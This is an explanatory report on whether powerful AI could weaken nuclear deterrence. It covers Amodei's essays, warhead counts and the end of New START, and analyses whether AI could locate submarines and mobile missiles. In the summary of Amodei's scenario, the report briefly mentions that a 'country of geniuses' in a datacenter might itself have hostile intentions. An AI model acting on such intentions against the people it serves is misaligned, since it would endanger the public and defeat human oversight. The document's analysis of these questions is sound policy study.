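# Advanced AI and nuclear deterrence: what could change, and whether national security officials take it seriously

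## What a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" means, and how nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them rely on the expectation that an enemy who struck first would suffer a terrible blow in return. That expectation rests on the fact that submarines are hard to find in the open ocean, missiles on lorries can move about, and states design their launch-order networks to survive an attack. Artificial intelligence matters here because much of the work of defeating these protections is intellectual, such as picking a faint signal out of noise or finding a flaw in software, and AI systems have improved very quickly at such tasks.

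Whether AI could undermine deterrence is a separate question from whether defence and intelligence officials believe it could and act on that belief. The answers may differ, since governments have in the past overlooked real dangers and spent heavily preparing for imaginary ones.

### The phrase and the thought experiment

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI might do in medicine and economic development. Amodei dislikes the usual term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He gives it six properties:

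1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and programming.
2. It can use everything a person has when working remotely: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
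5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless the physical world or other software holds it up.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

The word "country" refers to the many copies of the AI that could work at once. An intelligence service has a limited number of analysts to listen to sonar recordings or read satellite images, and powerful AI would in effect remove that shortage.

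A "country of geniuses" would still face the limits on intelligence that Amodei lists: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human institutions, and the laws of physics. These limits apply to nuclear forces too, though his essay does not develop the point. Even a brilliantly designed underwater sensor cannot find submarines until someone builds it and puts it in the sea. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, but not around the laws of physics, so much of the later argument is about how long that might take.

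In January 2026 he turned to the dangers. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or engineer, and it takes ten mental steps for every one that the rest of humanity can take. The reader is national security adviser to a major state and has to report on it. Amodei would worry about the country's own intentions, about terrorists who might hire its inhabitants, about a government or company that might use it to seize power, about mass unemployment, and about the sheer speed of change. He thinks a competent official would call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". (Fortune (2026) observed that he did not say which threat of a century ago he had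 in mind.)

Amodei writes that it would be absurd to shrug at such a country, yet shrugging "seems to be the view of many US policymakers". His claim about what officials think is checkable.

Amodei's essay describes how a state that owned a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might conquer others with swarms of autonomous drones. He supposes that some readers will trust a state facing conquest to deter this by threatening a nuclear response, but he is not sure the threat would hold. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or mount cyberattacks on the satellites used to detect launches. A state might also take over through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a moment when a nuclear response was plainly called for. In the notes he adds that an aggressor might call the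 defender's bluff, since it is unclear whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons against drones, and that disagreement between states about the strength of the deterrent could itself be destabilising. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to harden their forces, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI.

This is thin evidence. The passage gives no engineering details, and Amodei concedes that it may all be infeasible, but he argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also heads a company that supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China, so he has an interest in being believed, although the same essay lists AI companies among the actors to fear. As a remedy, he wants the United States and its allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI, and in 2024 he had already proposed a coalition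 of democracies with "robust military superiority". But China and Russia would then see the American AI as the hostile country of geniuses, and their own deterrents as in doubt.

By October 2026 AI had come some way towards the description but had not met it. In January Amodei could cite an estimate by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at work that takes a person about four hours. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) put an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, which is two working days, but warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. These results support Amodei, though a military planner would want a success rate far above half. Anthropic's own figures are evidence against him. In a September 2026 post on the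 pace of AI development, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, with humans supervising. If Claude were better than the best human experts, people would probably not still be leading the other three quarters. However, the share had risen from under 1 per cent in February, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

### How deterrence works

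A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on nuclear forces and the command system behind them, as distinct from attacks on cities. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. A state that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need to fire quickly, and its enemy has no good reason to launch a nuclear attack.

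A little arithmetic shows what AI would have to achieve. Let *N* be the number of warheads a state has ready, *s* the fraction that survives a first strike, *c* the fraction of survivors whose crews receive a valid order and launch, and *p* the fraction of those that get through any defences. The retaliation that arrives is then

*R* = *N* × *s* × *c* × *p*.

Suppose an attacker destroys nine in ten of a country's deployed warheads, half the surviving crews never receive a launch order, and defences stop half of the warheads launched. These fractions are invented for illustration. The United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed, so about 42 would still arrive. China has perhaps 34 deployed, so fewer than one would arrive on average, unless China had time to bring others out of storage. An improvement in an attacker's methods can therefore stop a small arsenal from deterring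 an attack while a large one still does.

The formula overstates the defender's strength because it treats the losses as independent. A single fault in a command network could cut off every crew at once, however well their missiles were hidden. The formula also overstates the attacker's position, because a leader considering a first strike does not know *s*, *c* or *p* and cannot test them. He has only estimates, and if they are wrong he loses cities. Deterrence depends on those estimates, so AI could weaken it by making an attacker confident, even wrongly. A defender's fear of such confidence could also do harm.

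States protect *s* by keeping warheads in different kinds of places. The United States and Russia each have a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

Silos are holes in the ground with thick lids. Everyone knows where they are, so they rely on their hardness and number for protection. An attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each, and probably more. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative US think tank that favours land-based missiles, argues that without silos an enemy could destroy bombers on their airfields and submarines in port with relatively few weapons. This is correct, but an attacker with enough warheads could destroy the silos too.

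Mobile launchers and aircraft survive by moving. Russia and China put long-range missiles on large road vehicles that can leave their garrisons and disperse in a crisis. Bombers can take off on warning of an attack and, unlike missiles, can be called back. Both are vulnerable if an enemy can strike them before they leave base or track them afterward.

Submarines on patrol are the most secure of all nuclear forces because seawater hides them, but communicating with them is slower and more difficult. They also concentrate many warheads in a few vessels. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had about 970 warheads on submarine missiles, 400 on land-based missiles, 300 at bomber bases and about 100 bombs in Europe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 14 US missile submarines. Russia deploys most of its strategic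 warheads on land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. If AI made submarines easy to find, the United States would therefore lose more than Russia would, and Britain, whose present force is entirely at sea, would lose most of all. Whether AI could find submarines or mobile missiles is an engineering question.

The fraction *c* depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and people that warn of attack and carry a launch order. Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and radars confirm their course. Officers judge whether the warning is real, a leader decides whether to launch, and a coded order goes out to crews, who check that it is authentic before they act. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so a government that means to fire its silo missiles before they are hit has only minutes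 to complete the whole sequence. This practice, called launch on warning, protects the missiles but makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume its main uses are predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. Its role appears modest, and it is thought to have no part in launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Outsiders have to rely on assumptions because every nuclear-armed state keeps its NC3 secret.

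Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. Its first part, crisis stability, fails when each side fears losing its forces if it waits. This can happen even when neither government wants war, if each thinks the other may be about to strike and that going first is less bad than going second. Putting multiple warheads on one missile makes this worse, since a single attacking missile can then destroy several silos, and a silo that holds several warheads is a better target. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* lists the spread of such missiles among the most destabilising current developments, along with "entanglement", the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. Because of this overlap, an attack with conventional weapons may hit nuclear ones, or look like an attempt to. India struck Pakistani air and missile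 bases that probably have nuclear roles during the two countries' short conflict in May 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

Arms-race stability fails more slowly. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack builds more warheads, new launchers or better defences. Its rival sees these as a threat and responds with its own buildup, and both may end up less secure than before. Worries about what AI might be able to do could start such a race long before any AI system could find a submarine.

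### The arsenals, and the end of New START

At the start of 2026, the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads. The figures below are estimates from SIPRI (2026). "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The "stockpile" also includes warheads in storage for military use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
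|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world's total number of warheads is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300 and still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the usable stockpile is about 130 warheads larger than a year earlier. China's stockpile is growing fastest. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it still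 stores most of its warheads separately from the missiles. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States each holds.

Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all. (The deployed figures in the table are higher partly because SIPRI counts the weapons stored at bomber bases.) According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010, it entered into force in February 2011, the parties extended it for five years in 2021, and Russia suspended it in February 2023. In September 2025, Moscow offered to keep to the central limits for one more year, without verification.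 President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but no agreement followed. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Within hours, Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension, Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. He wants China to join, but China refuses, arguing that it has only a fraction of the others' warheads. In June, SIPRI still recorded no successor treaty.

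Now that New START has expired, both countries are free to put more warheads on missiles and bombers they already have. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent, arming bombers within hours or days. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators of the treaty, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Declarations under the treaty also used to supply official figures on strategic deployments, which Kristensen and Korda now have to do without. Estimates of what a rival has, and of what would survive an attack, were therefore becoming less certain even before powerful AI became a factor.

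### Three beliefs, and a scale for seriousness

Officials often talk about AI, but most of what they say has no bearing on deterrence. Sorting their statements requires separating three beliefs that are easily confused. This division and the scale further down were devised for this report to help assess the evidence, and no government uses either.

An official may hold any of three different beliefs about AI. The first is that AI is useful to armed forces. Any ministry that buys software to sort drone footage or predict engine failures believes this, and the maintenance and monitoring tools in NC3 are evidence only of this belief. The second is that powerful AI could arrive within years, which someone may believe while thinking only of jobs or economic growth. The third is that AI could weaken nuclear retaliation. An admiral who worries about better sonar processing holds a version of this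 third belief, even if the admiral has never heard of the "country of geniuses" idea.

Amodei's hypothetical national security adviser would have to believe both that powerful AI may come soon and that it may put the second strike in doubt. A large military budget for AI doesn't show that officials hold either belief. Neither does a speech about keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, which may express only distrust of today's software.

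Belief is also cheap until somebody spends time or money on it. The scale therefore runs from the least costly response to the most costly:

1. Mention: an official or an official document names the possibility.
2. Office: a named person or body has the task of following it. The US committee on AGI belongs here at least.
3. Analysis: a law or a minister requires a written assessment, preferably with a deadline.
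4. Rehearsal: staffs play the case through in exercises and draw up plans for it.
5. Change: the government alters its military posture, what it buys, or what it seeks from other states.

Two recent nuclear policy decisions, neither related to AI, belong at the top of the scale because they clearly show that a government took something seriously. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads, and in 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 nuclear-capable aircraft from the United States.

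The scale has two weaknesses. First, plans and exercises for nuclear war are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so a lack of public reports of rehearsals is poor evidence that none take place. A lack of public reports of mentions or offices is stronger evidence that there are none. Second, governments change their forces for many reasons at once. The United States is already modernising its NC3 as part of a general replacement of ageing nuclear systems, and a more robust network might well be harder for an AI system to attack. Such a programme belongs at the top of the scale only if the people in charge of it cite powerful AI as a reason.

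## Engineering assessments: could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

If AI could find submarines at sea and missiles on lorries, the fraction of warheads that survives a first strike, *s*, would fall close to zero for any state that relies on hiding its warheads.

Strategists worried about this long before Amodei did. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Lieber and Press argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. In a talk with the same title, Lieber explained that states had relied on hardening and concealment, and that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing had undercut both. Both men wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal, so they saw an opportunity as well as a danger.

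In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040, partly by helping states track and target one another's hidden forces. The report drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Geist and Lohn thought that an adversary's beliefs about AI might matter as much as what AI could do. Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and the analysis of very large data sets might expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unsure whether they could retaliate after a first strike.

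The main objection was that these arguments contained too little engineering analysis. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for their judgement as it applied to American missile submarines.

### From a sensor reading to a destroyed target

An attacker has to complete five steps to destroy a hidden weapon. The first is sensing, in which an instrument picks up a sign of the target, such as sound, a radar echo, exhaust gas or a distortion of the local magnetic field. Analysis cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor, so this step depends on physics and on how many sensors the attacker has in the right places.

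A person or program then has to separate the signal from noise. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more submarines, but also causes more false alarms from whales, cargo ships and waves. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calls this trade-off unavoidable, and argues that signal processing cannot in general make up for quieter submarines in a noisier sea. The size of the ocean makes the trade-off severe. Suppose ten submarines are somewhere in 40 million square kilometres of water, which the attacker divides into 400,000 squares of ten kilometres by ten. A detector that never misses a submarine and raises a false alarm in one empty square in a thousand would report the ten submarines along with about 400 false contacts. AI could reduce the false alarms to one in 100,000, leaving only about four, if the data contained something that distinguished a submarine from everything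 else.

The third step is to combine data from many sources. A faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance and a trace of a wake may together be convincing even if each is worthless alone, as long as their errors are unrelated. Current AI looks strongest at this step, because part of the difficulty is the volume of data. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process.

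The attacker must also keep tracking a submarine after finding it, because it moves. If it travels at *v* kilometres an hour, then *t* hours after the last sighting it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles, or about 3.6 kilometres. A submarine moving at an assumed 10 kilometres an hour would travel that far in a little over 20 minutes. After three hours, the attacker would need about 70 such weapons to cover everywhere it might be, even if the areas they destroyed fitted together without overlapping.

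The last step is to strike every target at almost the same moment, because the first explosion alerts every surviving crew to the attack. Submarines and launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker has located them, but the attacker has to keep tracking each one accurately until the weapon arrives.

### The chance of destroying every target

If an attacker destroys each of *n* targets with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is *p*ⁿ. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate anyone's real capability.

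| Targets | All destroyed if *p* = 0.90 | All destroyed if *p* = 0.99 | *p* needed for a 95% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 35% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 mobile launchers | under 0.01% | 37% | 99.95% |

A method that works 99 times in 100 would still usually leave at least one of 100 launchers able to fire. The same arithmetic applies to submarines. Asia Times reported that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, had examined Chinese articles claiming that an AI-based system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. They pointed out that such a system would need layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the target's signature. Even if the claim were true, an attacker hunting ten submarines would sink all of them only about 60 per cent of the time.

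This arithmetic gives small fleets much less protection. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so *n* is 1 and the attacker's chance of complete success at sea is *p*.

How many misses an attacker can tolerate depends on how much each surviving submarine or launcher carries. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The average American boat carries about 70, if the estimated 970 are spread evenly over 14 boats, which is still far more than any attacker could withstand. A mobile launcher carries one missile. An attacker whose defences could reliably stop two missiles could therefore miss two launchers in a hundred without being hit, and at *p* = 0.99 the chance of missing no more than two is 92 per cent.

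The assumption of independence is hard to defend, because real attempts rely on the same satellites, software and intelligence. If the attacker relies on one AI model to identify every submarine from sonar data, and the defender has held back a decoy that fools it, the attacker would miss the whole fleet. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender has such a decoy, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot rise much above 95 per cent, however high *p* seemed in peacetime.

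A defender may have a shared weakness too. A manufacturing fault might give every submarine of a class the same faint hum, or a spy might sell the patrol schedule. An attacker who could find one boat could then find them all. With an average *p* of 0.95 against 100 launchers, the attacker destroys all of them about 0.6 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent, but 95 per cent of the time if they succeed or fail together. A defender who relies on the formula could therefore feel much too safe. However, the attacker would have to be sure that the shared weakness existed, and nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine.

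### Submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, including radar, but low-frequency sound travels a long way in it, so navies find submarines mostly by listening. This worked during the Cold War, when the United States laid underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to pass through to reach the open Atlantic. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then closed in. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who recalled that his staff knew where each Soviet missile submarine was, and had an attack submarine following each one at sea.

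That history is evidence against the view that submarines are inherently safe. It also shows how defenders respond. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles, so its submarines no longer had to cross the gap, and it kept the submarines in defended waters near home, which strategists call bastions. Submarines also grew quieter. According to Stefanick, the range at which one submarine can hear another appears to be shrinking despite better sonar, and nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. Warmer seas are also helping to hide them. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that acoustic detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas studied.

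Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, can detect even a silent submarine, though hull coatings absorb some of the pulse. It also reveals the position of the ship using it. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at 50 to 100 kilometres. At those ranges, covering 40 million square kilometres at once would take about 1,300 to 5,100 ships, far more than any navy has.

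Magnetic detection is harder still. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. Ordinary magnetometers reach a few hundred metres. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 with a claimed range of 6 kilometres, but covering the same 40 million square kilometres would take about 350,000 of them. Such a detector could confirm a submarine's position if the attacker already knew roughly where it was.

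Pimpale gives satellites the most weight because they could search the whole ocean. A moving submarine can leave a slight wake on the surface, which synthetic aperture radar can detect in some conditions. This radar combines many echoes into a detailed image and works at night and through cloud. The wake is clearest when the submarine is shallow or fast, so submarines can respond by going deeper and slower. Lidar measures distance with pulses of light, using wavelengths at which seawater is fairly clear. It can in principle find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, and Pimpale says that China is developing a version that would reach 500 metres. Cloud and sea ice block lidar, though Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for good weather. If the sky over each of ten submarines is clear half the time, independently, it is clear over all ten about one day in a thousand.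 The attacker would therefore need another way to track the submarines it had already found while it waited for clear sky over the rest.

Underwater drones might be able to track submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones are cheap and will always adapt faster than crewed submarines. Most drones today have little endurance and struggle to communicate secretly, and a submarine can shake one off by leading it past friendly warships, a practice the Soviets called "delousing". AI would help most with autonomy, since a drone that follows a submarine for weeks has to make its own decisions. It would not solve the problem of powering the drone, and diesel engines are noisy. Researchers at the Hoover Institution expect drones and quantum sensors to matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s, if they matter at all.

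Geography may matter more than any one sensor. Cote (2019) argued that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are noisier and stay closer to home, so an enemy knows roughly where to look but has to search waters full of hostile ships, aircraft, mines and fixed sensors. Stefanick argues that new sensors will protect submarines sooner than they threaten them, because they are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than on the far side of an ocean. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was part-way through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War. The United States has fewer attack submarines to hunt with than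 it did during the Cold War, having had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in total in 2022.

In the most recent specialist assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He called the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. Others disagree, including Stupples, an expert quoted by Asia Times, who thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. But even Pimpale, who believes AI could upset deterrence, suspects that better sonar processing alone would leave submarines with their present advantage.

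### Mobile missiles

Mobile missile launchers are much easier to detect than submarines because they are large lorries visible to satellites, but finding them in time has proved difficult. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to Breaking Defense, the US-led coalition diverted hundreds of strike sorties to a largely unsuccessful hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Iraq was a much weaker opponent than Russia or China, and coalition aircraft could fly over its territory.

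Sensors have improved a great deal since then. Radar satellites used to have trouble with moving objects, but now even commercial ones can image a moving lorry. Pimpale says that such satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could cover 30 kilometres between passes, or wait in a shelter and move only when no satellite was overhead. With enough satellites, there would be no gaps between passes. The United States plans a constellation for tracking moving ground targets, with the first satellite due to launch in 2028.

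AI is well suited to finding mobile missile launchers. States parade their launchers in public, so there are plenty of photographs to train a program to recognise them, along with data on their weight and speed. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search, and therefore bombard, by orders of magnitude. American forces are already worried about their own launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' conventional mobile missiles would survive under Chinese surveillance.

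A country can protect its mobile missiles with cheap, effective countermeasures. Metal netting over a road blocks radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Ordinary cameras can see through the netting, so the defender covers it with opaque cloth. Launchers can also hide in the radar shadows of mountains. Jammers can drown out the radar echo, although they reveal their own position. Driving faster helps because doubling the speed of a launcher that can go in any direction quadruples the area in which it might be. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, stress that a country can do all this without advanced AI of its own.

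Decoys make the later steps harder. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and builds nine convincing dummies for each. An attacker that cannot tell them apart would have to strike 1,000 targets, and the United States has only about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads for all purposes. If the attacker's AI can usually tell them apart but mistakes one in ten real launchers for a dummy, ten launchers survive. The defender can also train that AI to make mistakes by moving real launchers and dummies in misleading ways when satellites can see them.

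Pimpale traces this contest further than most writers do. A satellite might detect exhaust gas seeping out of a mesh tunnel, using a form of lidar that measures how strongly the gas absorbs light. The defender could switch off the engines, run the launchers on electricity from a rail, or seal the tunnels and clean the air. Each measure costs more than the last. The missiles may survive, but the state loses the cheap mobility it bought them for. They end up in an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like the one the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s.

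Analysis from before modern AI was similarly inconclusive. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied whether a proposed American space radar could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but thought their survival was not guaranteed because the US arsenal was large enough to bombard wide areas. Since then, more satellites and better image analysis have helped the attacker, but China also has many more launchers.

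This applies only to launchers that have left their bases. In peacetime, Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons at known locations, so finding them doesn't require AI.

### Better analysis and faster science

Most of the specialists' reassurance concerns AI that gets more out of existing sensors. A country of geniuses might also invent better sensors, and quickly. Engineers can estimate how much better software would improve a sonar array whose properties they know, but nobody can say much about how well a sensor that hasn't been invented yet would work.

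*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives the clearest picture of the second possibility. It describes a scenario in which AI, by 2030, makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast, producing a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the technology would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's planned life. (The arithmetic implies that the boat will retire in about 2080, since a century of progress from 2030 reaches the level expected for 2130.) A navy cannot redesign a submarine's hull as a company updates software, so the boat might have to hide from sensors far more advanced than those it was designed to evade.

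Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict timelines. They work for a company that sells AI, and they give no reason for choosing a tenfold speed-up. A research programme also includes work that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building instruments, taking them to sea and waiting for data. If thinking makes up 70 per cent of the work and AI does it 100 times as fast, while the other 30 per cent takes as long as before, the whole programme runs only about 3.3 times as fast. For it to run ten times as fast, physical work could make up no more than a tenth of the total.

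But a 3.3-fold speedup would be enough to worry a navy. Sensors expected in 2063 would arrive in 2040, and those expected in 2080 would arrive in about 2045, when the last Columbia-class boats would still be fairly new. OpenAI's point that science could advance faster than shipyards can respond therefore holds even with a much smaller speedup than OpenAI assumes.

A better objection is that faster research doesn't always succeed. Even a century of work cannot change the rate at which a magnetic field weakens with distance. Some of the effort would also go into quieter machinery, better decoys and submarines that dive deeper. A new sensor could overturn the balance only if it is physically possible. Pimpale's most radical candidate is a detector for neutrinos, particles that pour out of a submarine's reactor and pass through any shielding. Nearly all of them pass through detectors too, so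 the detectors have to be very large. One of the best known, in Japan, contains about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that a quantum effect might make the apparatus far smaller, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. Powerful AI might settle such a question in months, but it could find that the physics rules the detector out.

### Would a large lead in AI be enough?

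Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, both in their *Foreign Affairs* essay "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" and at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. This matters because they think a state with a secure second strike can resist domination even by a rival with much better AI. They give three main reasons for expecting deterrence to survive: physics limits what sensors can detect; defenders respond to each new threat, often with simple measures; and an attacker needs near certainty, since one missed submarine could destroy its cities. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty, a claim he would presumably doubt.

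The opposing case comes from Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, where he is a research fellow, and has a background in computer science. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what a disarming attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the moral taboo against nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all of these tasks are physically possible, and that they have protected deterrence because they cost too much. He therefore focuses on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends on a weapon. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then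 build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could afford to respond.

Pimpale's AI is more modest than Amodei's. It automates most programming and much design, but need not be superintelligent. This makes his scenario easier to believe and lets a reader check its economics, but the tenfold fall in costs looks too large. In the accounts he cites, from the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of what they sell, including materials and the labour of building and launching it. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production cost. Pimpale anticipates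 this objection, arguing that much of production is office work too and that bought-in parts are expensive because of their makers' research costs. For example, an instrument that a satellite uses to find its bearings may sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He may be right about such parts, but he concedes in his longer essay that mass production depends on unwritten skills that AI might find difficult to learn.

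Pimpale's argument about time is stronger. In Winter-Levy and Lalwani's account, defenders always have a chance to respond, but Pimpale asks how long the response would take. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could build a system for finding submarines in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with excellent AI. In the years between, the older submarines could be exposed. This challenges Stefanick, who assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors at roughly the same pace. If one of them gets several years ahead, his argument is less reassuring. Winter-Levy himself mentions a partial precedent. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s, which gave the US Navy a temporary advantage, though never one good enough for a disarming strike.

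With mobile missiles, the defender can act faster than the attacker. Pimpale believes that a state could put up mesh tunnels and build decoys within months, whereas satellites take at least a year or two. An attacker would therefore have to deploy its satellites without the defender understanding their purpose. He suggests that it could convert an existing constellation, such as SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, into a covert radar network. A constellation of submarine-hunting lidars would be harder to disguise, and he admits that the secrecy might not last.

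The lead also has to last. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. If a surveillance system took two to four years to build, a rival seven months behind would have equally good AI long before it was finished, and could use that AI to design countermeasures. His scenario therefore requires the gap to widen. He thinks it may, because AI can speed up AI research and governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories. Lalwani accepts that a very fast advance "could really change the calculus". So the disagreement is largely about whether one country can get years ahead in AI and stay there, which knowledge of submarines cannot settle.

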